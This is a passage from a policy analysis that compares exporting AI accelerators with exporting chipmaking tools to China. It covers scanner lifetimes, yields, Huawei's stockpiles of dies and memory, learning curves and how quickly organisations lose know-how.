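The same group was more cautious in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. That pace would have put the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected it to take somewhat longer. In early 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed 2030 or a little after, according to ICLE. The group has moved its dates earlier in every revision since February, which is a reason to give the slower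 forecasts less weight, though not to ignore them.

The choice of date can reverse the ranking of chips and tools. Take the earlier example of one country with 500,000 imported accelerators and another with tools to make 100,000 a year, but suppose that the tools take two years to install. If all the chips are equally good and none break, the two compare as follows:

| Years after delivery | Imported accelerators | Accelerators made with imported tools | Total work by imported accelerators (chip-years) | Total work by accelerators from the tools (chip-years) |
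|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 500,000 | 0 | 1.0 million | 0 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 0.45 million |
| 10 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 5.0 million | 3.2 million |

The tools contribute nothing in the first two years. The country that imported them has as many accelerators as the country that imported chips after seven years, but its accelerators take almost fourteen years to do as much total work. Total work is the better measure for lasting products such as trained models and research results, so the imported chips keep their advantage for longer when these products are counted. Better chip designs would bring both dates forward, because the fab could make newer chips while the imported ones stayed the same. Better algorithms would also bring them forward, because they make each hour of computing in later years worth more.

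Over two years, finished chips clearly have more strategic value to China than chipmaking tools. CFR estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Over ten years, the tools have more value, provided they keep working. Even if the decisive period came in 2030, an H200 delivered today would already be older than chips usually are when they stop being used for frontier AI, while a fab that took two years to install would have been running for about two years.

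A government that doesn't know the date has to weigh the two cases. In the example, suppose the decisive period comes after either two years or ten, and that the imported chips are worthless after ten. If *p* is the chance of the early date, chips and tools are equally risky to release when

*p* × 500,000 = (1 − *p*) × 800,000,

which gives *p* = 62%. A different fab or a different number of chips would move the break-even point. But 62% is within the AI Futures Project's range for AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, so someone who takes that forecast seriously can't assume that finished chips are the safer thing to sell.

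Theft could make chips matter even more over a short period. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights as well. China would then have the model without having to develop it, and its supply of accelerators would limit how many copies it could run. Chips too old to train such a model might still run it. In that case, the option to end sales later would be worth very little, because China could put the chips it already had to their most important use before Washington decided to end them.

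## How long do chipmaking tools stay useful after a cut-off?

Imported tools take a year or more to produce their first accelerators, so their value to the buyer depends on how long they keep working after that. ASML's lithography scanners often work for decades. But ASML has supplied parts and engineers for most of that time, and a cut-off could end that support.

### Decades in the fab, five years in the accounts

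*Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article on ASML's website (Powers, 2023), reports that about 95% of the lithography systems the company sold in the past 30 years are still in use. At the end of 2022 that came to more than 5,000 machines. About 1,800 of them belonged to the PAS 5500 series, which ASML launched in 1991 and plans to support until at least 2035, 44 years later.

The 95% figure covers machines ranging from almost new to 30 years old, so the share still working must be lower among the oldest, but it can't be much lower. If 5,000 machines are 95% of those sold, about 260 have gone out of use. Even if all 260 came from the oldest third, 85% of that third would still be working.

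Many old machines now do different work from what they were built for. The PAS 5500s now print sensors, power electronics and optical parts, often on smaller wafers. ASML buys back machines that customers no longer need, takes them apart, repairs them and sells them with a new warranty. It sold 38 refurbished systems in 2024 and has sold more than 500 in all, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. ASML now also sells refurbished early models from its NXT line, which includes its newer immersion scanners.

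Chipmaking tools can last much longer than chipmakers' accounts assume. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, writes off its machines over at most five years, and Intel has used eight years for some of its own since 2023. A scanner from the early 1990s has lasted about 30 years. Accelerators also outlast their accounting lives, but only by a few years.

All these figures describe machines that could get parts and repairs from their maker. In 2025, ASML earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold (ASML, 2026). That is around €1.5 million for each machine in use, although the figure for new EUV machines is probably much higher. No comparable record exists for a large group of scanners that lost their maker's support.

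### How an old scanner makes 7-nanometre-class chips

The wavelength of a scanner's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. SemiAnalysis gives the standard formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how much light the lens can collect, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process but can't go below 0.25. An immersion scanner uses light of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35, so its limit is

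0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres.

If the lines and the gaps between them are both 36 nanometres wide, a new line can start about every 71 nanometres. The finest lines on a 7-nanometre-class chip have to repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres. (The "7" is only a name.)

Fabs close this gap with a kind of multi-patterning called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The scanner first prints lines at a spacing it can manage. Other machines coat those lines with a thin film, then etch away everything except the film on the lines' sides, which leaves two thinner lines in place of each original. Repeating these steps gives four. In theory, the method brings the spacing down from 71 nanometres to about 18. TSMC and SMIC both made 7-nanometre chips this way. SemiAnalysis thinks a fab could print the 28-nanometre spacing in TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV.

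The method produces only parallel lines, so the fab has to use the scanner again to cut them to length. For less regular layers, the fab splits the pattern over two or more exposures, which have to line up to within a few nanometres.

钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, an opinion column on a Chinese technology news site, estimates that SMIC takes two to three times as long as TSMC to make a wafer, at a 40–50% higher cost. It puts SMIC's yield at just over 50% in 2025. The column gives no sources for these numbers, and some of its other figures contradict each other, so these estimates are rough at best.

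Little of the extra cost can come from the scanner. An immersion scanner costs $30–45 million, according to *China DUV Risks For ASML*, an investment newsletter by helioscapitalpartner. Spread over five years of full use, that is $4–6 an exposure, or $140–210 for a wafer that needs 35 exposures. The rest must come mainly from additional coating and etching and from the chips the fab throws away.

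Poor yield hurts accelerators more than phone chips because they are larger. A wafer has a certain number of defects per square centimetre, and a bigger die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to contain one. If D is the density of defects and A the area of the die, then roughly

yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

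Huawei seems to have redesigned its accelerators for this reason. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 each. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18% to 35%. About 143 of them fit on a wafer instead of 80, so the number of good dies per wafer rises from 14 to about 51. Huawei gave up some performance per chip to get more chips from the same tools.

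### What China bought, and what SMIC made

The 90 immersion scanners that McGuire counted in 2024 were part of a rush to buy before controls tightened. ASML's revenue from China that year was about $10.9 billion, or 36% of its total sales. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that Chinese chipmakers were buying earlier than they otherwise would have. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the tools and spare parts they had bought. CSIS concludes that many of the tools had probably not yet been installed.

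China's share of ASML's system sales then fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That fits the stockpiling explanation, although rising EUV sales to other countries would have lowered China's share anyway.

@lithos_graphein (2026) estimates in *Lithography War* that 350 advanced lithography tools are now running in China. The author is pseudonymous, but the number is plausible. Tom's Hardware mentions only "dozens" of high-end DUV machines, but Chinese companies bought more than that in 2024 alone.

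SMIC lost access to EUV in 2019. In December 2020 the United States blacklisted the company and blocked it from getting equipment needed only for nodes of 10 nanometres or below. In October 2022 the United States extended its tool controls to much of China's advanced chipmaking. Huawei nevertheless released a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, found that SMIC had since improved the process to fit more transistors into the same area, but that the chip was much less efficient than its foreign rivals.

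SMIC's output has grown too. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC had capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. A second Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, has started 7-nanometre-class production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

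This is good evidence that a fab can keep improving with tools that are no longer the best. It is weaker evidence about a full cut-off, because SMIC could still buy immersion scanners for most of this period and ASML could still maintain them.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, well above the 630,000 that IFP had expected from all of China. Huawei also seems to have beaten its own plans. In 2025 it intended to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which cites Bloomberg. At two dies each, that would have been enough for only 800,000 accelerators. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

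### Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory

Many of Huawei's accelerators contain foreign parts that Chinese tools didn't make. In 2024 Huawei got round US controls by buying about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. CSIS's government sources estimated that the wafers yielded more than 2 million dies, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. SemiAnalysis estimated over 2.9 million, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

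The 910C uses two of these dies, and about 75% of the chips survive packaging. The stockpile was therefore enough for

2.0 million ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 accelerators

on the lower estimate, or about 1.1 million on the higher one. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected it to run out within nine months.

Huawei also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the United States blocked further sales, and Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Epoch expects the last of these stacks to go into accelerators in 2026.

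Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

| Source of memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling estimates are very uncertain because Epoch infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. But if they are about right, a third of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 depend on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from a stock that is nearly gone.

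The stockpiled dies and HBM each lasted about two years. In that time SMIC's tools went on producing wafers and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, learned to make HBM. Epoch expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough HBM by 2028 for Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents a year without foreign memory. The stockpiles had a lasting effect because they kept Huawei's production going while Chinese factories were still too small to replace them.

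### How many accelerators can one scanner make?

One can estimate a scanner's yearly output of accelerators as

(exposures a year ÷ exposures per wafer) × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield.

The investment newsletter assumes that a scanner handles 175 wafers an hour and is available 97% of the time. That gives

175 × 24 × 365 × 0.97 ≈ 1.49 million exposures a year.

Chipmakers don't publish how many immersion exposures a 7-nanometre-class wafer needs, but 35 is a reasonable guess for a design with a lot of multi-patterning. We can use the 51 good dies per wafer worked out above for the Ascend 950, and the 75% packaging yield that CSIS heard about for the 910C. An Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, according to Epoch's figures.

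These inputs are generous, since they assume the scanner always has wafers to process. In a more cautious case, the scanner is in use half as much, each wafer needs 50 exposures, and each wafer yields half as many good dies.

| | Full use | Cautious case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposures a year | 1.49 million | 0.74 million |
| Exposures per wafer | 35 | 50 |
| Wafers a year | 42,500 | 14,900 |
| Good dies per wafer | 51 | 25 |
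| Accelerators a year | 810,000 | 140,000 |
| H100-equivalents a year | 410,000 | 70,000 |

Even in the cautious case, one scanner could print enough processors each year for almost as much computing capacity as the 75,000 H200s that Alibaba has permission to buy.

A scanner can't make accelerators alone. The slowest machine in the fab limits the output of the whole line, and the accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese HBM will be enough for only 240,000 Ascends in 2026, so a single scanner in full use could print more processors than China has HBM for. Another imported scanner would then add no accelerator output until HBM production caught up, unless Huawei used slower memory.

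By the same calculation, China seems to have plenty of scanners already. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC's advanced lines would need 17 fully used scanners, or 48 in the cautious case, out of an estimated 350 in the country. Most of the others presumably make memory or less advanced chips, and some older models can't align exposures accurately enough for 7-nanometre work. Still, ending scanner sales now would probably do little to limit SMIC's accelerator output for some years.

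Analysts disagree about what does limit it. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, blame SMIC's small 7nm capacity. The Chinese column gives the same explanation, with estimates that SMIC can supply 2.6 million AI chips a year and that Chinese companies want 4.2 million. Its forecast for SMIC's capacity is 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. At that rate, 2.6 million chips a year is only about three per wafer, so either yields are far worse than in the cautious case, or most of the wafers go to phone chips and other processors.

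SemiAnalysis and Epoch think memory is the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be more than enough for millions of Ascend dies. Epoch's account is more convincing because it traces each type of Ascend to a supply of memory. If it is right, the imported tools that matter most for the next few years are in memory fabs. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, and CXMT needs machines for all of them.

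### From delivery to production

Chips from a new production line take over a year to reach the shops after the scanner arrives, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. The Chinese column gives three to five years for a line like SMIC's, including the time to choose the process settings and raise the yield. Even on a working line, SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

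Some of the tools that China bought in 2024 may have produced their first accelerators only in 2026, and others may not do so until 2028 or later. A ban on sales affects production with the same delay, so SMIC's capacity could keep rising for several years after the last delivery.

A slow start also means that a country importing tools takes longer to catch up with one importing chips. In the earlier example, it caught up after seven years, including two spent on installation. If installation took four years, it would need nine years to catch up.

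The buyer is also most vulnerable during this delay. In October 2018, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker that was about to start production at a new fab costing more than $5 billion. The American memory maker Micron had accused Jinhua of using stolen designs. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work. By early 2019 the fab had all but stopped, even though its machines were in place.

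When the United States blacklisted SMIC and Jinhua, both had imported tools. SMIC also had working production lines and years of experience running them, while Jinhua was relying on UMC for its process and on the toolmakers to get the machines going. A cut-off can make a fab's tools almost worthless for a time if it comes before the fab has reached a good yield, but may only slow the fab's growth if it comes a few years later.

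However, a US court acquitted Jinhua in 2024, and Epoch lists it among the Chinese memory makers that will probably have significant HBM capacity by 2030. If so, the cut-off delayed China's use of the tools in Jinhua's fab by years but didn't prevent it.

### Can the machines run without ASML?

Experts disagree on whether the machines would gradually break down or hardly be affected. In October 2023 Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls, said that the controls also covered components and that the machines "will break down at some point or another", according to the Taipei Times. McGuire and the experts whom Egan and Nie consulted also doubt that China could keep its DUV machines going without ASML. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the opposite. He said in November 2026 that if ASML left, somebody else would immediately start servicing the machines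 under another brand, and that this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment in fabs that were still running normally (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, on the Chinese news site Guancha). Both men had an interest in the question, Fouquet because of ASML's business and Estevez because of the US controls, and neither said how many years the machines would last.

The best test so far comes from the October 2022 controls, which stopped American toolmakers from installing and repairing equipment on China's advanced lines. SMIC has increased its output since then, which supports Fouquet's view on etching and coating machines. Scanners may be harder to maintain, because very few companies could make a replacement lens or laser.

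Chinese fabs have some protection against a parts shortage because they stocked up on spares during the buying rush and could take parts from less important machines. ASML's recycling policy page, *Circular economy*, says the company itself harvests parts from scanners that are no longer in use.

A scanner would still do a lot of work even if it declined quickly. If its output falls by a fraction d each year after servicing ends, its total output from then on is

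1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1 ÷ d years of full production.

If output falls by 20% a year after a cut-off, total future production equals five years of output at the original rate, or ten years if it falls by 10% a year. In the cautious case above, five years of output from one scanner is 350,000 H100-equivalents.

China could also protect its most important lines by moving scanners from less important ones. Suppose all 350 scanners could print 7-nanometre-class chips, which is optimistic, and the number still working fell by 20% a year. The number would take about nine years to fall to 48, which is how many SMIC's present capacity needs in the cautious case. Other industries would run short of chips long before then, so makers of cars and household appliances might be hurt first.

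### When an old tool stops being an advantage

An immersion scanner can work for 30 years but never print the newest chips. Epoch, like CSIS, expects SMIC to get no further than 5 nanometres without EUV, at least until the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips, the Rubin generation, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC plans to move by 2028 to a process that keeps its chips about twice as dense as SMIC's. ASML is allowed to maintain its scanners in China but not to upgrade them much, although Tom's Hardware mentions reports of grey-market upgrades.

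Accelerators made with these tools are therefore already outdated when they are released. The Ascend 950 came out four years after the H100 and is only about half as fast. Epoch expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have about 17.5 times the rated speed of Huawei's.

Huawei hopes to get round the limit by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. It reports that a phone chip made this way has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside US export controls. But Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Both layers also have to work, so yield falls sharply as dies get larger. At the defect density in Epoch's example, about half of all stacks of two phone-sized dies would be good, compared with about 1% for two dies of 800 square millimetres. If Huawei can solve the yield problem, the same old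 scanners could produce much better accelerators, though each one would need more wafer area.

Importing tools doesn't stop the buyer's share of world computing capacity from shrinking either. Suppose imported tools had started making 879,000 H100-equivalents a year at the end of 2026, matching the chips that BIS approved for China. After three years they would have made 2.6 million. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the country's share would be tiny in both cases, at about 0.3% from the tools and 0.09% from a single batch of imported chips.

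Chinese-made scanners could end the remaining advantage of imported ones while the imported machines still work. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce immersion scanners in volume in two to five years, but no workable alternative to EUV within ten, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Getting a new line going takes a year or more, so Chinese scanners could be making chips in quantity between 2029 and 2032. From then on, an imported immersion scanner would save China money but wouldn't let it do anything it couldn't do with its own machines.

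That forecast date may be too early. The analyst IFP cited expected little progress in the next ten years. A 2015 Chinese government plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, but Chinese companies missed the first target. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought, by CSIS's count, nearly all of it for older nodes.

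Importing tools can delay the development of Chinese replacements. CSIS thinks the rush to buy foreign tools may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones, which would help explain why Chinese toolmakers' research spending has grown more slowly since 2021. If so, a country that allowed more tool sales and later stopped them would leave China with more foreign machines but a weaker industry to replace them. The machines would give China an advantage for longer, but China would be in more trouble when they broke down.

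## Does acquired know-how last?

If ASML's engineers left China, the manuals and the Chinese engineers they had trained would stay. Bucy's task force was right that nobody can take know-how back. But skilled people retire or get out of practice, and the process they know can go out of date.

### Written and tacit knowledge

Chip designs and recipes for process steps are files that can be copied, so a government that regrets sharing them can only withhold later versions. The files can still become useless, because a recipe is written for a particular machine and a chip design for a particular process node.

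Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully explain. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a textbook. People pass on skills like this by working together. If a government calls its engineers home from abroad, their local colleagues keep what they have already learned from them.

In one chapter of the book, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi ask whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. One designer had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook. Others said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Factory skills were also hard to write down. Workers preparing metal parts for one warhead had to strip off a layer of oxide, and they could tell when it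 was gone better by eye than with any instrument.

The Soviet Union tried to build an atomic bomb from written knowledge alone. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American plutonium bomb, gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of it, but nobody from the American project joined them. They took four years to build and test a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. But they also had to create an atomic industry in those years, so the four years overstate how much the lack of tacit knowledge delayed them. The first Soviet test worked, and the first British, French, Chinese and Indian tests seem to have worked too.

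MacKenzie and Spinardi think that the skill of designing nuclear weapons might vanish if nobody designed or built any for about two generations. Their prediction rests partly on evidence from designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had reason to stress the value of experience. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons. An export cut-off does not dismantle a chip industry in this way, because its engineers keep working.

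### How much experience is worth

Economists measure know-how in manufacturing with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output to date doubles:

C = C₁ × E^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit and E is experience, measured by total output so far. Each doubling of E cuts the unit cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), so a 20% learning rate means b is about 0.32.

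The best-known estimate for chips comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which used quarterly data on 32 companies that sold DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, between 1974 and 1992. The learning rate averaged 20% across DRAM generations. Most of the saving comes from better yield. Early in a chip's life a company may discard 90% of its output, and later less than 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a good chip to a ninth. At a 20% learning rate, that takes about ten doublings of total output, or a thousandfold increase.

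The companies kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow had to infer them from prices and market shares. Their results mostly held up under other assumptions. One exception was that the learning rate for one generation dropped from 18% to 1% when they allowed costs to fall over time regardless of output. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for companies making several products at once. It also found that companies learn most at the start of a product's life, which is when outside help would save the most money.

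A company also learns from its rivals. Irwin and Klenow wrote its experience roughly as

E = own output + s × everyone else's output,

and found that s was about 0.3. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. It made no difference whether the rival was in the same country. Since the rest of the industry usually produced more than three times as much as any one company, most companies got more of their experience from others than from themselves.

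Some foreign know-how would therefore have reached China without any export relief, and it belongs in the baseline for calculating the residual advantage. The amount is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell whether know-how spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or engineers swapping information. American controls now restrict some of these channels, so Chinese fabs may learn less from foreign rivals than Japanese fabs did in the 1980s.

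### Why a head start shrinks

The learning curve shows how quickly acquired know-how loses its value even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose that foreign help is worth H wafers of experience to a fab, which has since made Q wafers of its own. Its unit cost, compared with what it would have been without the help, is

(Q ÷ (Q + H))^0.32.

Once the fab has made as many wafers as it would have needed to learn the same things without help, its costs are 20% lower than they would have been. The saving falls to 9% at three times as many wafers and 3% at nine times as many. If the help replaced the experience of making a million wafers and the fab makes 60,000 a month, roughly SMIC's advanced capacity, it reaches those points after about 17 months, 4 years and 12.5 years.

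The formula assumes that the fab could have started without help. If it couldn't, the help was worth far more than a cost saving, and the right measure is how many years sooner the fab started. The formula also counts foreign experience as fully useful at the new fab, which may be wrong. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, better yields come from deliberate work to improve them, and some of what engineers learn applies only where they developed the process. A fab that receives the process from elsewhere has to learn that part again.

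Experience may also lose its value when a fab moves to a new product. Irwin and Klenow tested whether a company's experience with one generation of DRAM cut its costs in the next, and found a sizeable effect in only two of seven cases. In one generation, seven newcomers successfully entered the market while five experienced companies left. But Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROM, another kind of memory chip. Neither study covers processors, so it is unclear which result applies to accelerators.

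SMIC's know-how may last longer because the company lacks EUV machines. If it has to stay near 7 nanometres for years, its engineers can keep using what they know about that process. TSMC's engineers have to learn a new process every few years, though they make much better chips as a result.

### How fast do organisations forget?

Some economists add forgetting to the learning curve. Experience next month is then

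E(next month) = δ × E(this month) + this month's output,

where δ is the share of experience that survives the month. If production stops, experience halves in ln 0.5 ÷ ln δ months.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated δ for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, standardised cargo ships, during the Second World War. kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by the researcher César Hidalgo, which puts the loss they found at 15% to 25% a month. At 25%, the half-life is

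ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.75 ≈ 2.4 months.

This was probably far too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. The new estimates were much smaller, and Thompson concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which is harder to reconcile with a rate of zero.

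Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience a year, or 4% a month, while making the L-1011 airliner. After Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, each plane took more labour to build instead of less.

The effect of a year without production depends heavily on which estimate is right. The last column uses the 20% learning rate for chips.

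| Estimate | Experience lost per month | Half-life | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | about 200% |
| Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | 87% |
| Thompson, Hidalgo's high figure | 6% | 11 months | 48% | 27% |
| Benkard | 4% | 17 months | 61% | 17% |
| Thompson, Hidalgo's low figure | 3% | 23 months | 69% | 12% |
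| Thompson, if forgetting is zero | 0% | none | 100% | 0% |

Costs rise much more slowly than experience disappears, because losing half of a company's experience undoes only the last doubling. On all but the two highest estimates, a company could stop production for a year and restart with costs less than a third higher.

A fab would probably lose know-how more slowly than a wartime shipyard did, because much of that know-how is stored in its machines' recipes and in years of wafer measurements. The shipyard depended more on the skills of individual welders and fitters, many of whom were new to the job.

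### A fab that keeps running

All this forgetting happens when production stops or falls. If a fab makes the same number of wafers every month, its experience settles at

monthly output ÷ (1 − δ).

At Benkard's 4% monthly loss, a fab's experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output. The fab gains experience faster than it loses it until it reaches that level, and after that its experience falls only if its output does. If a parts shortage permanently halved the fab's output, its experience would eventually halve too, and its unit cost would rise by a quarter.

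SMIC's advanced output has grown since the controls began, so its engineers are getting more practice every year. *Learning by Doing in a Multiproduct Manufacturing Environment*, by Egelman, Epple and colleagues, also gives reason to doubt that a factory loses much know-how while it is running. The study used ten years of weekly production and staff records from a leading maker of high-technology components, and found no sign that the factory's knowledge decayed. One factory can't settle the matter, but this one resembled a fab much more closely than a shipyard does.

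A cut-off could still make a fab lose particular skills. If no new scanners arrive, engineers get no practice installing them. If foreign staff used to handle a rare repair, the local engineers who watched them may have forgotten the details by the time the fault comes back. But a cut-off gives engineers no reason to forget the main work of making wafers. That know-how would lose value mainly because other countries' fabs improved.

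### Hygon and AMD's processor design

In 2016 AMD agreed to license the design of its Zen processor core to joint ventures with THATIC, a Chinese investment company, for $293 million plus royalties. One of the ventures, Hygon, released its first server chip, the Dhyana, in 2018. It was nearly identical to AMD's first-generation Zen server chip, apart from Chinese encryption functions. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Hygon and its partners, and AMD gave them no later designs.

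Hygon kept the Zen design and continued to improve it. It released several more generations of server processors and started selling AI accelerators. In 2025 it set out plans for a processor with 128 cores, four times as many as the Dhyana. Each core would run four streams of instructions at once. AMD's Zen cores run only two, so Hygon's engineers had evidently learned enough to change the licensed design substantially.

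After the cut-off, Hygon had to improve a 2017 design on its own, while AMD released four more generations of Zen between 2019 and 2024. Hygon also doesn't own a fab, so it still depends on other companies to make its chips. But the licence seems to have given China a lasting benefit. Hygon has generally stayed ahead of Zhaoxin in servers, even though Zhaoxin, a Chinese company that makes compatible processors with technology from Taiwan's VIA, started earlier.

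Hygon used AMD's design files to make a working product within two years, and its engineers learned how to design the next one by adapting those files. If the US government had blacklisted Hygon in 2016, before it had a product, the files alone might have been worth much less.

### Qimonda's documents at CXMT

Qimonda, a German memory maker, filed for insolvency in 2009 and stopped production. If its experience had faded at Benkard's rate, less than 1% would have been left ten years later. Yet in 2019 CXMT said its technology drew on more than 10 million Qimonda documents, about 2.8 terabytes of data. CXMT began selling DRAM that year and later obtained former Qimonda patents.

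Written know-how can outlive the company that produced it, but someone has to bring it up to date. Qimonda was working on a process of about 46 nanometres when it failed, and CXMT's first products used a process of about 19 nanometres. CXMT spent billions of dollars on development to close that gap and hired experienced engineers from other memory makers.

CXMT may also have had more recent documents. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung researcher had copied details of hundreds of process steps by hand and given them to the company. If so, Qimonda's files explain only part of CXMT's success. The company got foreign knowledge from several sources, and an American ban on one kind of sale would have cut off few of them.

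### A Chinese EUV machine built by former ASML engineers

ASML has never sold China an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, but China has hired former ASML engineers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including some of these engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

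The project was also trying to put tacit knowledge into writing. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and rebuilding lithography machine components, and a camera over each desk recorded how they did it. The team got some of its parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets.

This team has the people that the Soviet bomb project lacked, but it has trouble getting some of the expertise that ASML buys from other companies. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors that focus the light in ASML's machines, and the Chinese team was struggling to obtain optics of similar quality. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. The Chinese team should be faster because it already knows many of the answers ASML had to find. The UBS analysts who expect no workable Chinese alternative within ten years evidently think it won't be much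 faster.

Industrial espionage may have contributed too. CSIS cites a 2023 report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that an ASML employee who had stolen trade secrets was now working for Huawei, which had filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022. China has obtained this know-how without any easing of export controls on EUV, so some of it belongs in the baseline of what China would learn anyway. Selling EUV machines to China would still add to it, because engineers could study complete machines and learn to keep them running.

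### Does using imported tools teach China to copy them?

Egan and Nie worry that Chinese engineers learn from foreign service staff, and there is quite strong evidence that they learn to run a fab this way. Until October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help advanced Chinese fabs plan factories, install and repair machines, and solve production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers had even done contract research on advanced processes for Chinese customers.

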